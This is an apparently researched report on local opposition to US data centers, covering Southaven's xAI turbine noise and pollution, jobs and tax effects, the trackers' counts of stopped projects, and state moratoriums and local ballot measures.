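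xAI built a $7 million sound wall in Southaven. Musselwhite said it had reduced the noise, which Haley disputes. Officials told residents that neither the police nor code enforcement had the authority to act. In June, Haley, Logsdon and another neighbor sued the companies, alleging lost sleep, headaches and a violation of the city's own noise ordinance, the Memphis Flyer (2026) reported. The companies want the court to dismiss several of the claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. Uncertainty over who can stop the noise isn't unique to Southaven. JLARC found that some local governments in Virginia were unsure of their authority over data center noise, according to VACo, the state's association of counties.

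There is little direct evidence on how data center noise affects health. Mathias Basner, who studies sleep at the University of Pennsylvania, has found in the laboratory that noise briefly wakes people and raises their heart rate and blood pressure, even if they don't remember waking. But most research on noise outside the laboratory concerns traffic, trains and planes. A constant hum could be worse because it gives people no respite, or it could wake them less often because it has fewer sudden peaks. Basner wants more research, but he told WPLN News that officials should act on what they already know.

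### Air pollution in Southaven

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which can worsen asthma and help form smog. Logsdon installed three air monitors at her home to find out what her family was breathing. In a preliminary analysis of four months of readings, fine particles exceeded the EPA's daily health standard about a third of the time. The monitors couldn't show how much of the pollution came from the turbines. Readings from the same place before August 2025 would have been a useful comparison.

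The civil rights group NAACP, which is suing xAI, calculated that 33 of the temporary turbines could produce 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. xAI estimated in its permit application that the 41 permanent turbines that will replace them could emit more than 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants and 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. If both estimates are right, the permanent plant will be considerably cleaner than the temporary one, but it will still be one of the state's largest fossil fuel power plants.

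Mississippi let the company start without an air permit because the turbines were on trailers. In July 2025, the state's environmental department classified them as "mobile sources" if each stayed no more than 12 months. The EPA said in January 2026 that temporary turbines might still need permits. More than 300 people attended a state hearing on the permanent plant, and every speaker opposed it. In March, the state permit board unanimously approved the plant's permit (Stribling, 2026, *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*).

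Delays in building the permanent plant led to another concession. On July 30, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) set retirement dates for all 69 temporary turbines but let 13 of them run beyond 12 months. Some received extensions of up to five months, according to *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026). The table groups the turbines in the order's inventory by pollution controls and year of arrival.

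| Temporary turbines | Number | Capacity | Pollution control | Last retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan 130 models | 14 | 231 MW | Catalysts | December 31, 2026 |
| Other models, added in 2025 | 13 | 345 MW | Purified water | December 17, 2026 |
| Other models, added in 2026 | 42 | 1,200 MW | Purified water | July 14, 2027 |

The catalysts remove nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and other pollutants from the exhaust. Injecting purified water cools the flame so that it forms less nitrogen oxide, but this is generally less effective. The regulators justified the extension by saying the Titan turbines could meet the limits for the permanent plant. That is a sensible reason to favor the Titans, but they provide only 13% of the capacity and must shut down by the end of 2026, while the 42 turbines without catalysts can stay into 2027. The order requires emissions tests only for the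 14 Titans, not for the turbines most likely to pollute heavily.

The company and the regulators agreed in the order that running the turbines without permits had not broken state rules. A federal court has since rejected the main reason for that conclusion. The NAACP sued in April under the Clean Air Act, arguing that dozens of turbines in one place amount to a power plant. The Justice Department tried to intervene on xAI's side, citing national security, but the judge refused on October 20, according to Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP.

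On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air pollution plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reported that she also confirmed the NAACP's right to sue. The ruling didn't decide whether xAI had violated the Clean Air Act, but it seriously weakened the company's defense.

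Southaven's experience is a poor guide to data centers that use grid power. Their backup diesel generators also emit pollutants but normally run only for tests and emergencies. JLARC described their use in Virginia as "minimal" and said existing rules largely prevented harm. The 99 diesel generators planned for the site in Frederick County, Maryland, could therefore pollute much less than Southaven's 69 turbines, which run day and night. But more communities may soon be in Southaven's position. The Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit, counted more than 70 planned data centers that would generate their own power from gas, with a total capacity of 143 GW, though many may never be built.

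### Land and property values

A data center on farmland takes that land out of production for decades, and its roads and power lines can break up natural habitats. If 1,500 new data centers each took 1,000 acres of farmland, the total would be 1.5 million acres, less than 0.2% of the country's farmland. The loss matters most locally, including to farmers who rent the affected fields.

Evidence on property values is thin. Haley fears that he couldn't sell his house of 20 years for enough to move, and the residents' lawsuit alleges that values have fallen, but neither shows how much of a loss the turbines caused. To measure that, researchers would need to compare how sale prices near a data center changed after it opened with how prices changed for similar homes farther away. The result would also depend on the site, since a quiet building behind trees is very different from a gas plant at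 the end of the street.

### Jobs during and after construction

JLARC's figures support the complaint that data centers create few permanent jobs. A typical 250,000-square-foot building, the size of the one proposed in Ilion, New York, employs about 50 people once finished, roughly half of them contract workers. Up to 1,500 people may work on a site during construction, which takes 12 to 18 months for one building. If all 1,500 worked for the whole period, they would do as much work as the building's 50 workers do in 30 to 45 years.

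The data center industry supports about 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, but 59,000 of them are in construction and depend on companies continuing to build. The jobs pay fairly well. JLARC's figures work out to an average annual labor income of about $73,000 per job in construction and $80,000 in operations. GMU CARE considers it equally misleading to say that data centers bring almost no jobs and to promise tens of thousands of permanent ones.

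Towns can use these figures as a rough check on a developer's promises. Brian O'Neill's study predicted 839 permanent jobs in 2 million square feet of buildings in Plymouth Township, Pennsylvania. At the Virginia rate, that much space would employ about 400 people. His study may include jobs at suppliers, which the figure of 50 per building excludes. The township should find out whether it does before relying on the higher number.

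New jobs can also replace old ones. xAI expects to employ 145 people at first in a third data center, in a Southaven warehouse it bought from a logistics company. Dozens of warehouse employees lost their jobs after the sale.

### Loudoun County's revenue and Virginia's tax exemption

Tax revenue is usually the strongest local argument for a data center. Local governments in Virginia tax the real estate and the business equipment inside it. The equipment can be worth more than the building, but it loses value quickly. If a county taxes $1 billion worth of servers at 2% and their assessed value halves in two years, the annual revenue falls from $20 million to $10 million unless the owner buys new ones.

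Data centers can bring a locality a lot of tax revenue. In Loudoun County they provide almost half of property tax revenue, according to Wachtel, but Loudoun is unusual. JLARC examined five Virginia localities with relatively mature data center markets and found that the industry provided between 1% and 31% of all local revenue, the Fredericksburg Free Press reported. The 31% is almost certainly Loudoun's figure, and it is compatible with Wachtel's because the county also has income from sources other than property tax. Some localities have also sharply reduced their equipment tax to attract data centers, so they collect less from a similar building.

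Despite the money, Loudoun's board voted 7 to 2 in March 2025 to end by-right approval of data centers. Applications filed before February 12 that year can still proceed under the old rules.

The state of Virginia has fared much worse than Loudoun. Since 2010, it has exempted large data centers from sales tax on equipment such as computers and generators, and about 90% of the industry uses the exemption, according to WHRO (2024). JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*, reported that the exemption cost the state $2.7 billion from fiscal 2015 to 2024, including $1 billion in fiscal 2024. That was 53% of Virginia's spending on economic incentives over the decade.

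JLARC estimated that the state gets back about 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar it gives up through the exemption. At that rate, the exemption's net cost in fiscal 2024 was about $520 million. The estimate leaves out what Loudoun and other counties collect. It also depends on how many data centers would have come to Virginia without the exemption, because the state gains nothing by exempting those.

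The exemption therefore helps some parts of Virginia at the expense of others. A county with many data centers can gain far more than its residents lose through the state budget, while people in a county with none share the cost but get little in return. Supporters who cite Loudoun's revenue and critics who cite the state's losses can both be right.

In July 2026, Virginia began taxing the electricity that data centers use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, but kept their sales tax exemption. A data center running at 100 MW all year would pay about $9.6 million. The state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year. That is more than the exemption's net cost in fiscal 2024, but the exemption has probably become more expensive since. The electricity tax ends in June 2028, while the exemption runs until 2035, or until 2040 or 2050 for companies that meet higher targets for investment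 and jobs. A legislative subcommittee is due to recommend changes by December 15.

Memphis will spend a quarter of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, on public projects in zip codes within five miles of two of the sites. Companies in Memphis often negotiate property tax cuts of up to 75%, but the mayor says xAI didn't ask for one.

Musselwhite expects xAI to add $20 million to Southaven's $83 million budget by 2028, which he says would pay for more police officers, firefighters and road repairs. Shannon Samsa, a health care worker who opposes the turbines, told him at a city meeting that "not all money is good money".

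## How many projects the opposition has stopped

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reported at least 20 cancellations, worth more than $41.7 billion, in the same quarter. If Data Center Watch's count includes a similar number of cancellations, about 55 of its 75 projects were only delayed and may still be built.

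### The trackers side by side

Heatmap Pro counts only projects that developers or officials canceled after local pushback. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 GW, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*.

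Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, runs another tracker and counted 16 projects that community opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). Local governments formally denied seven of the projects, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion, which happens to be the same as Data Center Watch's first total, for 2023 to early 2025.

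Egan, writing for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources, reported the longest list, with 112 canceled or delayed projects that were due to start construction between 2025 and 2027. The table also includes Data Center Watch's 2025 total, from Fortune (2026), and its second-quarter figures, from TechSpot.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
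| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–March 2026 | Canceled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Industrial Info Resources | Construction due 2025–2027 | Canceled or delayed | 112 | $58 billion |

Each tracker's figures are best compared with its own earlier figures, because the trackers count different things; Relae, for example, leaves out delays. The 2026 figures (75, then 45, then 16) do not show that the opposition is collapsing. By Relae's own count, cancellations more than doubled in a year.

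The fall in Data Center Watch's own count from 75 to 45 is harder to interpret. Its totals have always varied widely. The second quarter of 2025 alone accounted for $98 billion of that year's $156 billion, so a few huge projects can make one quarter look exceptional. Successful opposition can also lower the count, because a county that has banned data centers no longer receives proposals to block.

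The rise since 2024 may partly reflect growth in the number of proposals. Gizmodo raised this possibility about Heatmap's figures and reported the researchers' answer that cancellations had quadrupled in a year while data centers' electricity use grew by about 22%. This comparison is weak because the data centers using electricity now were proposed years ago. Cancellations should be compared with new proposals, but those are also hard to count. In figures from the data firm Cleanview, published by Construction Dive, planned projects tripled between March and August 2026 and operating ones rose by 124%. The number of operating data centers can't have more than doubled in five months, so Cleanview must have been finding many it had missed before. Opposition trackers probably get better at finding cases too.

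### What counts as blocked or delayed

Data Center Watch explained its method in its first report, which listed 16 projects by name. It calls a project blocked when officials deny it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It calls a project delayed when opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. A long review, a lawsuit or a redesign can count as a disruption.

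Delays vary widely. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission denied a permit for a four-story data center in March 2024, and the city council approved the project that August. Data Center Watch still listed it as delayed in March 2025 because it was running five months late. The list also included the projects in Powhatan County and Fort Worth, though both had won their final zoning votes.

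A blocked project may come back. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan near Phoenix in May 2024, after residents fought the rezoning. Three months later it announced a similar project in the same area, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so it still counted the original $14 billion as blocked, which was more than three-quarters of its $18 billion total. Under Data Center Watch's own rule, a revived project should count as delayed. But it also counted DC Blox's plan near Richmond as blocked, at the full $500 million, although the company had returned to the same property with a smaller building.

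### What a stopped project is worth

The dollar figures are less reliable than the counts. Relae's 16 projects average $4 billion each, and Industrial Info's 112 average about $520 million. Relae may have found mostly very large projects, and the firms may also value projects differently. A developer can announce the cost of the first building or of the whole campus, with or without the computers inside. Fortune valued the data center in Saline Township, Michigan, at $16 billion, but another estimate is $43 billion.

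Data Center Watch listed some projects at values other than their construction cost, such as $79 million for the Santa Clara project, which is what the developer had paid for the property. Three other projects in the same report, two of them Amazon's, had no disclosed value, so they added nothing to the total. These errors make the total too low, but counting a project's full value for a five-month delay exaggerates the harm to the developer.

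Numbers also change when other outlets repeat them. The summary of Johnson's article puts the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, which must be a mistake given the $64 billion in a single quarter. Data Center Watch counted 75 projects blocked or delayed in three months, but Tom's Hardware reported that opponents had "successfully blocked" more than 75 in four months. A headline in Data Center Watch's list of its press coverage gave a total of nearly $200 billion, apparently by adding the first two quarters of 2026. That sum may count a project twice if it was delayed in both quarters.

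Checking these counts can be expensive. Data Center Watch charged $2,500 for its report on the second quarter of 2025. Its free summary for early 2026 names none of the 75 projects, and the full list is in a report that it sells. Its parent company, 10a Labs, has a commercial interest in showing that local opposition is a serious risk, because its customers pay to understand that risk. Heatmap Pro also sells data. The counts may still be accurate, and the first Data Center Watch report is easy to criticize mainly because it was free and described every case.

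### Wake County and the problem of causes

In early 2026, Natelli Investments withdrew its plan for a 250 MW data center in Wake County, North Carolina. The campus would have had six buildings about 70 feet tall on some 190 acres. The developer needed a town to annex and rezone the land. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Natelli blamed changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed construction. But residents had also protested, signed petitions and spoken at public meetings about water, air quality and costs.

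Protests may stop projects by getting zoning rules changed. In Peculiar, Missouri, a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar campaigned against a $1.5 billion project in 2024, and the protest worked by getting officials to remove data centers from the uses the zoning code allowed. If the ordinance in Wake County changed for the same reason, the opposition deserves most of the credit for stopping the project there, but the protests may have made little difference if officials had planned the changes anyway.

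Natelli may also have had business reasons. A delay makes holding land more expensive and can make a developer lose a tenant or its place in line for power. A developer already struggling to find a tenant might prefer to blame the zoning. Separating these causes would require knowing when officials began drafting the changes, when the protests started, and how far Natelli had gotten with tenants and its utility. That last detail is usually confidential, and Data Center Watch works from public sources such as local news, government filings and social media. The group warned in its first report that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

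A single project canceled for uncertain reasons can noticeably change a total. The largest cancellation Heatmap counted in early 2026 was Project Jarvis, a 1 GW campus near Port St. Lucie, Florida, worth up to $13.5 billion. The project lost a key planning board vote in October 2025, but the developers didn't withdraw until February, after Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed new regulation of AI. Local opposition clearly hurt the project, but the governor's proposal may have led the developers to withdraw. Jarvis accounts for almost a third of the value Heatmap counted that quarter.

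### Emporia, and the projects that win

In Emporia, Kansas, police arrested a teacher who had clapped for an opponent of the Flint Hills Digital Campus, a proposed data center. The city commission still approved the project's zoning that night. Critics had warned that the project could strain the power supply and harm water quality. Tom's Hardware's *Teacher arrested for clapping in support of opposition* describes it as gigawatt-scale and notes that it still needs permits before construction can start.

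Emporia doesn't yet belong on a list of blocked or delayed projects. None of these trackers publishes a count of projects that overcame strong opposition, so the opponents' success rate is unknown. TechSpot reports that the 45 projects in the second quarter made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. But a firm that looks for opposition tends to find disputed projects, so this doesn't mean that opponents block or delay half of all proposals.

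Emporia's Flint Hills campus could still be counted as delayed if a lawsuit or a slow permit holds it up. Data Center Watch counted Fort Worth's project as delayed after the city council had approved it, partly because the developer still needed approval for its site plan.

### Comparing stopped projects with AI spending

The largest technology companies kept increasing their spending as opposition grew. Worldwide capital spending on data centers rose 57% in 2025 to more than $700 billion, according to CIO Dive. In October, Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total about $740 billion. By October, these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according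 to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*.

Data Center Watch's totals for the first half of 2026 add up to $198 billion, or 27% of the $740 billion the four companies plan to spend that year. This does not mean the opposition stopped a quarter of the build-out, because a project's value includes all the spending its developer expects over many years, while the $740 billion covers only one. If the $198 billion were spread evenly over eight years, it would be about $25 billion a year, or 3% of the four companies' plans.

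Even 3% isn't a real estimate of the effect. Many of the projects belong to developers other than the four companies and might never have found the money or a tenant. Delaying a project only postpones its spending. The four companies also build abroad and spend money on things other than data centers. The $3 trillion is also a poor comparison because it includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items.

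### Whether AI has less computing power as a result

Computing capacity is a better measure than money of how much the opposition has stopped. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks data center construction through local filings and satellite images. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that over six months, the firm's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that the biggest technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other developers build and lease out.

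Their explanation is that most cancellations involve early-stage projects, with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. There are many such projects. In April, the operator of the main Texas grid was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Most of that could never be built, so a council that rejects an early-stage project may be stopping one that would have failed anyway.

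SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, and the article is partly an advertisement for them. But its customers invest based on these numbers and would soon notice if the capacity didn't appear. The more important limitation is that a steady forecast for 2026 provides almost no evidence about capacity in 2028 or later, when most of the projects that opponents stopped in 2026 would have opened. A data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land to completion.

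The research firm Sightline Climate was gloomier, estimating that 30% to 50% of the projects due to open in 2026 would be late, according to Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026). It blamed power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. Some who repeated the claim said that half of the year's capacity had been canceled, and in July Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) still reported possible delays on that scale. But Sightline's database contained only nine canceled projects in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's list leans toward big, speculative announcements, which are the most likely to be delayed.

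Data center projects also run late where nobody protests. Axios reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were delayed. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a data center for the AI cloud company Nebius in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that it took 10 or 11, because suppliers delivered late and installing equipment took longer than expected. Construction Dive reports waits of 40 to 60 weeks or more for some electrical equipment, without which a finished building can't be used. Connecting to the grid can take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

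Equipment shortages reduce the effect of a town's refusal to host a data center. If the supply of transformers limits construction, rejecting one site doesn't reduce the number of data centers that open, because the manufacturer sells the transformers to the next customer. The opposition would limit AI's growth more directly if suitable sites became scarcer than equipment.

Relocation further reduces the opposition's effect. Large companies hold land in several places, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say developers increasingly withdraw before a vote so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public rejection. The developers then try a friendlier county or redesign the project. But moving takes time, and the next town may object too. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew from Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024 and then from nearby Burns Harbor that October. Moving will also get harder as more places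 adopt moratoriums before anyone applies to build.

Project Jupiter in New Mexico is the best example of a major AI project that opponents helped slow down. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the site to have power until 2029. The original plan relied on two sets of gas turbines. Much stricter permit rules apply at 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the requested limit for each set was just under that. State regulators calculated that one set could emit up to 521 tons. In March, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and extended their review by three months.

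Oracle dropped the turbines in April and applied to use cleaner fuel cells, which also need gas. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land. FERC's staff then objected that the pipeline lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office, and in May the agency began a full review. Public opposition contributed to the delay, but so did an ambitious permit application and the lack of an easy pipeline route. This delay matters more for AI than any other, but the best-known count may not include it. Jupiter's announced value of $165 billion is more than Data Center Watch's total for any quarter, so the tracker must have left the project out or valued it at much less.

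Customers would probably miss any capacity lost after 2026. Amazon's cloud business has already sold most of its capacity for 2027 and "a good chunk" of 2028, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*, though that excludes its main service for renting servers. Some industry executives told The Information that they now worry more about community resistance than about the supply of power. They have to find sites for the data centers that will open around the end of the decade, so they could be right to worry even if nearly everything planned for 2026 opens on time.

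## Moratoriums and votes

A developer that loses in one town can usually try another. A moratorium or ban also stops projects that nobody has proposed yet, and a statewide one applies in every town. By June 8, 2026, legislators in 14 states had considered a statewide moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government, but only those in Maine and New York had passed one.

The bills varied in which data centers they covered and how long the moratoriums would last. Virginia's bill covered data centers of 1 MW or more, while those in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100 MW, several times what a traditional data center uses. New Hampshire's moratorium would have lasted a year and Vermont's until 2030.

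### Maine's bill and the mill in Jay

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local agencies until November 1, 2027, from accepting applications for new data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). That threshold would have covered some traditional data centers as well as the huge ones built for AI.

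Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on April 24. In her veto letter, quoted in her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she called a moratorium "appropriate" because of what massive data centers had done to electricity rates and the environment in other states. She said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project in Jay, a town that lost its paper mill in 2023. After other plans for the mill failed, Jay had spent two years working on a $550 million data center there, according to E&E News' *Maine Gov. Mills vetoes data center moratorium bill*.

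Seth Berry, who runs the advocacy group Our Power, called the concerns about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse", News From The States reported. A political motive is possible because Mills was running for the US Senate at the time, but the veto seemed unlikely to win over her own party, since nearly every Democrat in the legislature had supported the bill. The bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

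Jay is an awkward case for people who think each community should decide for itself, because LD 307 would have blocked a data center that, according to Mills, the town strongly supported. Bills in Georgia, Michigan and South Carolina would similarly have forbidden local governments to approve data centers. Opponents elsewhere had the opposite complaint, that officials had forced a data center on a town that didn't want one.

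### New York's halt

On June 4, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 MW or more. Its sponsors had originally wanted three years. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, an instruction to state agencies that needed no vote.

The order stops the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary permits, which it can refuse, for building or expanding large data centers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). It applies to data centers that "consume or can consume" at least 50 MW, as quoted in Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). The words "can consume" prevent a developer from avoiding the order by promising to run a large site at low power. The exemptions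 include data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

The order sets no fixed end date for the halt, which lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes a generic environmental impact statement, a study of the whole industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, and news reports usually give that as the length of the halt.

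The legislature's bill also requires a study, but the final report is due no sooner than 18 months after the bill becomes law. The one-year pause would therefore end at least six months before the report was due.

The difference between 20 MW and 50 MW affects few of the projects New Yorkers have been arguing about. The proposals in Ilion, Lysander, Tonawanda and Massena are all at least 200 MW, and one in Albany is 180 MW. More importantly, the bill would pause the siting, construction and opening of data centers, while the order only holds back certain state permits. A developer that already has those permits, or doesn't need them, can keep building.

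Business critics said the order would kill jobs and drive investment out of the state, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). President Trump said Hochul had acted for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). The Rockland County Business Journal expected her to veto the legislature's bill now that she had her own measure. By December 2, a stricter bill, apparently the one from June, was on its way to her. A governor can withdraw an order alone, so it is easier to undo than a law.

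In August, Greg Abbott froze new data centers in Texas, so a halt was no longer something only Democratic governors would order.

### Port Washington, Festus and Monterey Park

Citizens can use a ballot measure in two main ways. According to MultiState, an initiative proposes a new rule, while a referendum lets voters overturn one that officials have passed. Officials can also put a question on the ballot.

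Port Washington, Wisconsin, held one of the first votes in April 2026. Vantage planned a $15 billion campus there for OpenAI and Oracle, with an estimated power demand of 3.5 GW, according to Ballotpedia (2026). The initiative, which didn't mention data centers, required voter approval for tax incremental districts with a starting value of at least $10 million or project costs exceeding $10 million. In these districts, a city uses the extra property tax from a development to pay for its roads, pipes and other costs.

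Voters approved the measure by 2,710 to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Business groups had sued before the vote, warning of a "dangerous precedent". City officials said they largely agreed with the groups but had to hold the vote. A judge let it go ahead but warned that a court could still invalidate the result, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Even if the rule survives, it gives residents a say over only one way of financing a project, and a developer that doesn't need a financing district can avoid it.

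Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed council members in an ordinary local election after a dispute over a data center. In June, 88.34% of voters in Monterey Park, California, a city of 60,000 near downtown Los Angeles, approved a permanent ban on data centers that the city council had put on the ballot. It was the first such ban in the state, according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026).

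### The 41 measures of November 3

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on November 3, all but one against data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures, in 18 communities, and Illinois had seven. Many of the measures did much less than ban data centers or halt every planned facility, so Mahoney overstates the results in writing that voters did one or the other in every case but the one exception.

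The table groups the measures by what they do. The Ohio entries combine Trapnell's list with Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026). Kansas and Maine also had measures.

| Kind of measure | Ohio | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky, Urbana | One community each in California and Florida |
| Size cap or other strict limit | Conneaut, Defiance, Grove City, Monroeville, Oregon, Pataskala, Sunbury, Trenton | Some in Illinois |
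| Decision on a particular site | Wilmington (four measures), Ashville | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Zoning, approval or financial rule | Monroe and Sprigg townships, Perry | Janesville, Wisconsin; Harwood, North Dakota (rejected) |
| Advisory question | None | Several in Illinois, one in New Jersey |

At least one of the "outright" bans in Ohio may allow small data centers. The table has eight Ohio communities with caps or other strict limits, but The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* counts nine initiatives modeled on a proposed statewide limit of 25 MW. A ban and a 25 MW cap would both rule out a hyperscale AI campus.

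Most of the caps and bans apply to future projects, and their effect on current ones is less certain. Trenton's measure passed 80% to 20%. Organizers hope it will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but it probably won't affect a four-building one already under construction nearby. Ashville voted to block a campus where work has started, and the developer could argue in court that it has a right to finish. In Upper Sandusky, Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW gas plant that would sell power to a data center another company would build next door. A ban on data centers might stop the plant only by depriving it of its customer.

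Perry's measure was milder. More than 87% of voters there supported requiring data centers that accept tax breaks to take out a bond, which works like insurance if the promised tax revenue doesn't arrive. Many supporters of data centers say they would accept something close to this, so the vote was a defeat for the industry only if any new condition counts as one.

According to Ballotpedia, the Janesville rule covers only the undeveloped part of one former General Motors site, although Trapnell describes it as requiring voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The council had been considering an $8 billion, 800 MW data center on the site, which would need a public vote. The questions in Illinois and New Jersey are only advisory, though an official who ignores the result risks losing the next election.

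Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Its voters rejected extra review requirements for industrial developments, including data centers. The result helped the industry, but it is weak evidence that Harwood's residents like data centers more than other Americans do, because people who wanted a new factory or disliked regulation also had a reason to vote no.

### How the measures got on the ballot

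The 40 to 1 record comes from communities that were not a random sample of the country. Citizens started more than half of the measures, according to Mahoney, and people rarely spend months collecting signatures for a vote they expect to lose.

Wilmington, Ohio, shows how much selection can matter. Opponents of a $6 billion data center needed at least 1,122 valid signatures, or 35% of the city's turnout in the last election for governor, to challenge the rezoning of four pieces of land. They submitted 1,529, equal to nearly half of that turnout. Some may have been invalid, but the campaign clearly had a lot of support long before the vote, in which about 80% of voters rejected the rezonings.

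Where opponents were weaker, there was often no vote. In Joplin, Missouri, they collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. The vote results leave out places like Joplin, which makes the opposition look more successful than it is.

The votes that took place also exclude some places where opponents were strong. In Frederick County, Maryland, the state's supreme court blocked a vote after election officials had found 21,029 valid signatures, more than the 15,611 required. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed a disputed data center ordinance instead of letting residents vote on it.

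Boulder City, Nevada, is a useful check on selection because officials put the question on the ballot there. They asked voters to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley, and voters still said no. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters across all the measures rejected data centers, only slightly more than the 71% of adults who told Gallup they opposed one in their area. Selection probably explains why the industry lost almost every vote, but it is less likely to explain why a majority opposed data centers.

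The 18 Ohio communities make up less than 1% of the state's more than 2,000 cities, villages and townships. Local governments there had adopted far more limits without a public vote, with over 125 moratoriums in force by September, according to a count Rogelberg cites.

### Ohio's statewide amendment

The group Conserve Ohio proposed a state constitutional amendment that would permanently prohibit the construction of data centers that use more than 25 MW anywhere in the state. The attorney general approved it for signature gathering on March 26, 2026, which left the group 97 days to collect 413,487 valid signatures, or more than 4,200 a day.

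The group did not collect enough signatures (The Vindicator, *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures*, 2026) and now hopes to reach the 2027 ballot (News and Sentinel, *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*, 2026). This failure is weak evidence about public opinion, because even popular amendments usually need a lot of money or time to qualify.

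November's election made the campaign's next attempt harder by raising the number of signatures it needs. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes in the latest election for governor, and *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that turnout was a record. In the same election, voters rejected data centers in 18 communities.

A vote on Conserve Ohio's amendment would probably be closer than the local results suggest. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, but the amendment is permanent. It would also apply to towns that want a data center, as Jay, Maine, did. After the election, the group asked state legislators for a 12-month moratorium, which is closer to what respondents favored.

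### Whether the issue decided elections

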